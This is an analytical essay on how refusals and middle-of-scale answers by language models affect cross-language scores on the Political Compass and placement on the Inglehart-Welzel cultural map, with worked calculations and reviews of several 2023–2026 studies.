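Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used matching for the Political Compass. They gave its 62 statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large four times each in English, Spanish and French, and required the models to reply with the number of an option. Of 3,720 planned replies, 3,711 were usable. Eight requests to Mistral Large failed because of rate limits, and one French reply was not a number.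 The researchers did not fill in the nine missing answers.

The Political Compass has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For a model and an axis, the shift between languages l and l′ is

Δ = (1/c) Σ (w̄_ql − w̄_ql′)

where w̄_ql is the average contribution of item q over the runs in language l, c is a constant that converts the total to the test's scale, and the sum covers only the items with valid replies in both languages.

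The language of the prompt made a considerable difference. GPT-3.5 moved furthest, from −5.7 on the economic axis in English to −0.9 in French (negative scores are to the left). Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five switched order when the prompts were in Spanish or French instead of English, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those switches mean little because the models were almost level. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 apart on the social axis in English.

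The researchers then tested whether the shifts persisted when they changed the questionnaire. With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 most robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. Paraphrasing had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish fell from 2.1 points with the official wording to practically zero with the paraphrased one. A different political test also produced gaps between languages, but not always for the same models. The study is therefore strong evidence that scores in different languages aren't interchangeable, but much weaker evidence that a particular language shifts a model's answers in a particular direction.

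Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that missing replies may reduce the number of items but "cannot by themselves create a difference between languages". This is true when a whole item is missing. If the model answers every item the same way in both languages, the matched difference is zero whichever items remain.

Comparing only items with valid replies in both languages doesn't remove this bias when the model refuses only some runs of an item. Suppose that in both English and French a model would choose "agree" (scored 2) in two of its four runs and "strongly agree" (scored 3) in the other two, but in French it refuses both of the "strongly agree" runs. The item still has valid replies in both languages, so it stays in the comparison. Its average is 2.5 in English and 2.0 in French, a gap produced entirely by refusals. The item in the earlier example would also stay in the comparison, with the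 same false gap of 0.86.

This hardly affects their results, because only nine replies were missing and eight of those were technical failures unrelated to the answer. The forced-choice format, with replies of at most five tokens, also left the models little room to refuse. The claim would be risky in a study with more refusals. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated homosexuality only once in 24 Hindi attempts, but that one rating would be enough to count the item as matched with English.

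Researchers can limit this bias by requiring a minimum share of valid runs in both languages. Pate and colleagues used a similar rule, excluding a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its replies were missing in any condition. A stricter threshold reduces the potential bias further but removes more of the items and models with the most refusals.

Matching also leaves fewer items to compare as the number of languages grows. If a model has a 90% chance of passing the threshold on an item in each language, independently of the others, it will pass in all 11 languages on only 31% of items. And if a model's opinions really differ between languages on the items it tends to refuse, matching removes the evidence of those differences.

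### Reporting limits

A researcher can report the lowest and highest means that the missing scores would allow, instead of guessing those scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, the distance between these limits is 9 × (1 − p). In the worked example, the limits are 4.6 and 7.3, so the true gap between B and A lies somewhere between −2.4 and +0.3. That range includes zero, so the two languages may not differ at all.

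The drawback is that the limits are often wide. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's survey, 93.5% of replies were valid overall, which would leave a range of about 0.6 points on a 10-point item. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating of homosexuality in Hindi, the range would be 8.6 of the 9 possible points, which reflects how little information the data contain.

Limits can also show that a gap is too large for refusals to explain. Mistral Large's yes rate on the Swiss votes was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, where it left 42% of the votes unanswered. Barmettler says the missing answers inflated the Romansh figure. That is about 23 yes votes, 5 no votes and 20 unanswered votes. If all 20 had been no votes, the yes rate would still be 23 out of 48, or 48%. Refusals could therefore account for at most 34 of the 65 percentage points between the languages. The remaining 31 points need another explanation,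 such as the model's poor grasp of Romansh.

A method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 gives narrower limits but also assumes that switching to language B only adds refusals. The runs that the model answers in B then correspond to 70% of its runs in A, but the researcher doesn't know which 70%. The method therefore calculates the mean score in A twice, once without the highest 30% of scores and once without the lowest 30%, and compares each mean with the mean in B. In the worked example, the two means in A are 6.14 and 7.86, so the gap lies between −1.7 and 0.

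The assumption fails if the switch also makes the model answer some runs that it would have refused in language A. The result covers only the runs that the model would answer in both languages.

### Modelling refusal and opinion separately

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a study scores refusals and answers together. They asked three models in English about people with various mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel in a social situation, such as renting someone a room, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

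The researchers then scored the replies for bias with seven automatic tools, such as word lists and judge models. Leaving out the refusals hid that the model refused one group twice as often. Including them was no better, because most tools that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones scored a polite refusal as unbiased. With one judge model, biased replies were 5.0 times as common for North Koreans as for Americans when refusals were left out, but only 3.8 times as common when they were included. Including refusals therefore made the model seem fairer to the group it refused more often. One word list showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because it contained the word "can" and matched it in "I can't".

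Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both how often the model refuses and how biased its answers are when it does answer, separately for each group. Their study compares nationalities, but the same approach works for languages. In the worked example, the model answers 100% of the time in language A, with a mean of 7.0, and 70% in language B, with a mean of 6.14. Given both results, a reader can see that the mean for B is based on fewer answers and may not be comparable with the mean for A.

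Separate results can also reveal changes that an average misses. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones, even though its average position had not changed.

This only works if the refusal rate is accurate, and small technical details can distort it. In a second set of questions, about what action to take, Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. The researchers' program initially gave a figure of 1.15 because it missed 20 refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. A program that has to recognise refusals in 11 languages has many more chances to make such mistakes.

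Reporting the two results separately doesn't correct the mean, which is still 6.14 in B. To correct it, researchers need to change how often the model answers without changing its opinion. A firmer instruction to choose might do this. Suppose a firmer prompt raises the valid reply rate in B from 70% to 100%. If the mean stays at 6.14, the refusals weren't biasing it. If it rises to 7.0, they probably were. But the firmer wording may also change the answers, as small changes in wording did for GPT-3.5 in tests by Röttger and colleagues. Researchers can check for this by using the firmer prompt on items that the model already answers every time, where the scores should stay the same.

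## How refusals and neutral answers move a model on the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised a cultural map that plots countries on two axes, using people's answers to ten survey items. Researchers often put language models on the Inglehart-Welzel map to see which countries the models' answers resemble. If a model refuses even one of the ten items, the researcher has to leave the model off the map, fill in the missing answer or drop the item.

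### From ten answers to two coordinates

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. It measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). Each axis reflects many attitudes, but *World Value Survey Data* explains that five indicators are enough to reproduce it. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, divide the ten items as follows.

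| Axis | Item | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness | 1 to 4 |
| | Trust in other people | Most can be trusted, or need to be careful |
| | Homosexuality | 1 to 10 |
| | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do |
| | Goals for the country | Two of four goals |
| Traditional to secular | Importance of God | 1 to 10 |
| | Abortion | 1 to 10 |
| | National pride | 1 to 4 |
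| | Greater respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad |
| | Qualities to teach children | Up to five of eleven |

Models often decline to answer several of these items. In the 11-language survey by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, abortion, national pride and homosexuality were among the items with the fewest valid replies.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe the calculation in detail. They pooled the answers of 393,536 people from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and then took four steps:

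1. They standardised each answer by subtracting the item's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. This makes a 3-point scale comparable with a 10-point one.
2. They used principal component analysis to find two weighted sums of the ten standardised answers, PC1 and PC2, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. They rotated the two sums, a step that makes each item count mainly towards one of them.
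3. They rescaled the sums to fit the published map, with x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01.
4. They averaged the coordinates of each country's respondents.

A person who gave the average answer to every item would score 0 on both components, which rescales to (0.38, −0.01) on the map. To place a model, the researchers treat it as one more respondent. They standardise its answers with the human averages and standard deviations, then apply the human weights and the same rescaling.

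The two components capture 39% of the variation between individuals, so two respondents, or two models, can share a point on the map and still disagree about a lot.

Missing answers from people also affect which countries appear on the map. Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had no valid data for at least one of the ten items, so Tao and colleagues excluded them, reducing the map from 112 countries to 107. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models in the study were furthest from the African and Islamic countries that remained.

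### Five GPT models in English

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). The models are now old, but the study (*PNAS Nexus*, September 2024) is still the usual starting point for work of this kind. The prompts were all in English and told the model to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person", "a world citizen" or one of seven similar descriptions. GPT-3 received only the first description because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could try the others.

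All five models were well towards the self-expression end, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These are the distances in map units for the four newer ones:

| Model | A country close to it | Furthest country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |

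The models differed more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average. Tao and colleagues suggest that the shared lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, the training texts or the values of an American development team, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

Refusals barely affected these positions because the researchers refined the instructions for each item until the models reliably replied with only a score or an option. They did this in English, and the instructions might work less well in another language.

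The study reports refusals only from a second experiment, in which the prompt named one of the 107 countries and told the model to answer as a person from there. With ten wordings per country, each item had 1,070 replies. GPT-3.5-turbo refused the homosexuality item twice and the abortion item 30 times, and the other models never refused.

Even these few refusals removed GPT-3.5-turbo's version of Libya, because Tao and colleagues deleted incomplete sets of answers. They write that the model refused the homosexuality item for Libya with all ten wordings, but that can't be right if it refused that item only twice in total. Perhaps most of the refusals for Libya were about abortion.

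In the second experiment, naming Jordan in the prompt reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's position from 4.10 units to 0.36, while naming Finland increased the distance from Finland's position from 0.20 units to 2.43. A refusal on a single item is unlikely to move a model that far.

### What one refusal does to a position

The effect of a refusal is easiest to calculate if each axis is the plain average of five standardised items. Let y be the score the model would have given, m the score that the researcher puts in its place, and s the standard deviation of the countries' averages on that item. The model then moves along the axis by

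(m − y) / (5 × s)

Suppose a model would rate homosexuality 9 but refuses to answer, and the researcher replaces the refusal with the scale midpoint, 5.5. If the standard deviation, s, is 2.3 (an illustrative figure), the score drops by 3.5 points, or 1.52 standard deviations. Dividing this by five gives a shift of about 0.30 towards the survival end.

Handling the refusal differently changes the model's position on the map. The next table assumes that the model's other four items average 1.0 on the self-expression side and that the average country rates homosexuality 4.6, the human average in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study.

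| Treatment of the homosexuality item | Position on the axis |
|---|---|
| The model answers 9 | 1.18 |
| Refusal, item left out | 1.00 |
| Refusal scored 5.5 | 0.88 |
| Refusal scored as the average country's answer | 0.80 |
| Refusal scored as 1 or as 10 | 0.49 or 1.27 |

Leaving the item out is not neutral either, because it amounts to assuming that the missing answer matches the average of the other four.

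The size of the shift depends on the rating the model would have given if it had answered. The average ratings in the 11-language survey were 8.7 for homosexuality and 5.6 for abortion. With those averages and the same spread of 2.3, scoring refusals as 5.5 would move a model by 0.28 on the horizontal axis for homosexuality, but by only 0.01 on the vertical axis for abortion. So the item with the most refusals is not necessarily the one that distorts the map most.

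If a model refuses only some of the time, the shift shrinks in proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals in that survey show what this could do to a comparison between languages. Assume that the model's underlying rating of homosexuality is 9 in every language, and that a researcher scores every invalid reply as 5.5:

| Prompt language | Valid replies on homosexuality | Shift towards survival values |
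|---|---|---|
| English | All | 0 |
| Chinese | 15 of 24 | 0.11 |
| Turkish | 9 of 24 | 0.19 |
| Arabic | 4 of 24 | 0.25 |
| Farsi | 1 of 24 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 1 of 24 | 0.29 |

The shifts are hypothetical, although the reply counts are real. The model's assumed opinion never changes, but the shifts make it look as if the model adapts to the culture, becoming more conservative when prompted in the language of a more conservative country.

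### Equal weights or principal components?

Whether a shift of 0.30 is large depends on the version of the map. With principal components, each item has its own weight and usually affects both axes, so a refusal on homosexuality would also move the model slightly up or down. The rescaling then multiplies any horizontal change by 1.81. If PC1 moved by 0.30, the model would move by 0.55 map units. This is small compared with the four or five units between the GPT models and Jordan, but more than the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. Such a shift could easily change which country is closest to a model without changing the general region.

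Equal weighting is used in research as well as in worked examples. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, September 2026) used it to compare how 40 countries moved on the map over about two decades with how Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus represent that movement. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but lagged several years behind and rarely reproduced a reversal.

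Unlike Tao and colleagues, Daryani and colleagues asked the model to estimate what share of a population would choose each option for each item. A model has less reason to refuse this task, since it is describing other people's opinions instead of giving its own. When a model did refuse, the researchers discarded the reply and asked again.

Their axes are shorter than those on the usual map, and the average country is only 0.40 units from the centre. They also standardise each item by the spread between individual respondents, which is normally wider than the spread between country averages, so the figure of 0.30 doesn't carry over directly. But the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 1 to 10 can't exceed 4.5. If homosexuality is one of five equally weighted items on its axis, replacing a 9 with 5.5 moves a model by at least 3.5 / (5 × 4.5), or 0.16. That is more than a third of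 the average country's distance from the centre.

The questions do not all carry equal weight. Daryani and colleagues score independence, perseverance, religious faith and obedience, four of the qualities for children, as separate components. With the usual division of items, those four would make up half of the vertical axis, and abortion would count for an eighth instead of a fifth. A refusal on abortion would then matter less than in the simple example.

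Equal weighting makes missing items easier to handle. Daryani and colleagues kept an item for a country only if more than half of respondents had answered it in every wave. If they dropped an item, they also dropped it from the models' scores for that country. This affected nine of the 40 countries. They note that the gaps were mostly in politically and morally sensitive items in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, so excluding those countries would have biased the sample.

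The same rule would work for matching items across languages. If a model refuses the homosexuality item in Hindi, the researcher recalculates the model's English position without that item.

### Why a neutral model does not land in the centre

A model that picks the middle of every scale can land away from the middle of the map, because standardising compares each answer with the average human answer, not with the midpoint of the scale. If the average country rates the importance of God at 7.5, a model that answers 5.5 scores as less religious than average and moves towards the secular end.

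The next table gives a worked example for the vertical axis, using invented averages and spreads. A positive number means a move towards secular values.

| Item | Neutral answer | Average country | Spread | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God (10 = very important) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Abortion (10 = always justifiable) | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| National pride (4 = not at all proud) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
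| Respect for authority (3 = a bad thing) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | +2.0 |
| Qualities for children (from −2 to 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average of the five scores is +1.2, so this model looks clearly secular even though it has taken no side on anything. It will be close to whichever countries are in that part of the map, and a list of nearest countries will make it look as if it shares their values.

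Countries near a model that gives neutral answers may not hold neutral views. If a country's answers on abortion are split evenly between 1 and 10, their average matches the model's midpoint answer, although hardly anyone there would give that answer.

It isn't clear what a neutral answer would be on some items. The trust question has only two options. "Might do" is the middle option for petitions, but someone who might sign a petition is not neutral about petitions. For national goals, the most neutral answer is to pick one goal about order or prices and one about free speech or public participation.

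Refusals and middle answers can shape where models land on the map, as in a study by Dang and colleagues. They asked small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma to answer as people from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. With ordinary survey questions, all three models clustered in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, but 40% of Qwen's replies were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. Llama left more questions unanswered when the persona was more detailed. It refused 10% of the time when the prompt simply named a country, and 30% when the prompt contained a detailed profile based on that country's survey answers.

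The researchers then replaced the survey items with everyday dilemmas. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers, so refusals could not occur. All three models moved further towards secular and self-expression values.

One explanation is that refusals and neutral answers had limited how far the models moved on the map. But the experiment also changed the questions, and opposing a holiday policy is not the same as finding God important. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and the dilemmas, their answers to the two were significantly related for only six of the ten items. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the movement came from removing neutral answers.

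### How far the wording moves a model

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, from August 2026, tests how stable these positions are. It repeats Tao and colleagues' method for 88 countries with complete data and 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Each model answered the ten items with 30 versions of the prompt, all in English. The versions paired each of ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral tone, a friendly one ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and a combative one ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively").

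The table gives each model's average position in the neutral tone. The last column is the share of valid answers across all 30 prompts and ten items, summed from the study's appendix.

| Model | x | y | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 100% |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 99% |
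| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | None | 79% |
| AceGPT-7B | None | None | 54% |

All ten models with a position are on the self-expression side, so the main finding of Tao and colleagues still holds. The exact positions are much less certain. GPT-4o is 0.45 units from the reference point the study takes from the earlier paper, more than twice its original distance from Finland.

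Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values.

Among the models that had a position on the map, Mistral-7B moved furthest and had the most missing answers. It answered the items on God and abortion for only 18 of the 30 prompts. The answers it did give about God varied widely, so refusals alone can't explain the movement. But if refusals were more common in one tone than another, they would have added to it.

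The study also compares noise with the differences between models. For each model and item, it adds the standard deviation across ten runs of one prompt to the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. It then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A result above 1 means that the model's answers vary more than the models differ from each other, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Abortion was the least reliable item and the qualities for children the most reliable. Even GPT-4o, a large commercial model, was above 1 on six of the ten items.

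Adding the two standard deviations is a strict test, as the study acknowledges, because the usual way of combining independent sources of noise gives a smaller total. As a remedy, it suggests leaving out items that score above 1. That would remove the four noisiest items for a typical model, but the items removed would differ between models, so the models' positions would no longer be based on the same questions.

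### When a refusal removes the model altogether

*Measurement Validity* didn't place a model on the cultural map if the model refused the same item with every prompt. Llama3.1-8B refused the items on homosexuality and abortion all 30 times, and the Arabic model AceGPT-7B refused the item on national pride all 30 times.

Some of these refusals were inconsistent in the repeated runs, which allowed more randomness in word choice. AceGPT gave a valid answer about national pride in five of ten attempts, and Llama gave a valid answer about homosexuality in three. Llama still never answered the abortion item. Whether a model has a place on the map can therefore depend partly on the randomness setting.

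The study attributes the refusals to safety training and argues that the better this training works, the less usable a model becomes for such surveys. This explanation fits Llama, which refused the two most contested items and answered nearly everything else. It fits AceGPT less well, because that model gave a valid answer to the question about happiness with only 6 of the 30 prompts, and few people would consider happiness a taboo subject. AceGPT may have had trouble with the format or replied that a machine has no feelings.

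The study fills AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with a zero, which puts the model at about (0.5, 1.5). The nearest countries are in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and none from the Middle East or North Africa is nearby. The model's apparent resemblance to Eastern Europe therefore depends partly on an answer it never gave. The study describes the zero as the middle of the scale, but if it was inserted after standardising, it represented the average country's answer instead, which could give a different position.

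The study takes AceGPT's result as evidence against the idea that training on Arabic texts would move a model towards Arab values. This is a weak test because the study did not prompt the model in Arabic. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves open whether AceGPT would refuse the same items in Arabic.

### The Economist's map of 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist put 25 current models on the map. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian news report on the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further towards self-expression values than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Every model was in the right half of the map except Talkie, which was trained only on texts published before 1931. Talkie was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

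A Czech report, Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, adds that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. It also says the models answered in English. It gives no refusal rates and doesn't explain how The Economist scored refusals, so readers can't tell whether any model's position resulted from missing answers.

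Models can be more extreme than whole countries on the map, even though Il Post describes chatbots as trained to give cautious, generic answers. This is partly because a country's position is an average of people who disagree. If 70% of a country's people rate homosexuality 10 and the rest rate it 1, the country's average is 7.3. A model that always answers 10 agrees with most of those people but lands well beyond their country on the map. In *Measurement Validity*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered 10 on this item every time.

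Scoring a refusal on homosexuality as 5.5 would move a model with liberal views back towards the survival end of the horizontal axis, so midpoint imputation can't explain a position beyond Sweden on that axis. On the vertical axis, neutral answers could make a model look more secular than it is if people on average lean towards the traditional side of the scales.

### Has anyone measured the effect of language?

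None of these studies measured how far a difference in refusal rates between languages moves a model on the map. Tao and colleagues and *Measurement Validity* used only English prompts, as did The Economist, according to Newstream. Agarwal and colleagues included questions in Hindi for their map, but they added an instruction not to refuse and allowed up to ten attempts per answer, which would have removed most of the refusals. The shifts of up to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore calculated from its refusal rates and an assumed opinion rather than observed.

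Refusals on items such as homosexuality differ between languages for some models, and refusals in English have been enough to remove two models from the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an obvious candidate for testing both effects together. It gave a valid answer to all ten items with all 30 English prompts, but in an informal test earlier in 2026 it refused every Hindi request to score a list of social topics. If it also refused the map's items in Hindi, it would have a position on the map in English but not in Hindi.

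A researcher who ran such a test could report limits on a model's position too. With five equally weighted items and a spread of 2.3, a model that always refuses one item on a 1-to-10 scale could be anywhere along a line 0.78 units long. Llama3.1-8B refused one such item on each axis, so with the same spread for both, it could be anywhere in a square with sides of 0.78. Refusals alone could explain the difference between a model's English and Hindi positions if the English position falls inside the Hindi square. Otherwise, some of its other answers must also have changed.
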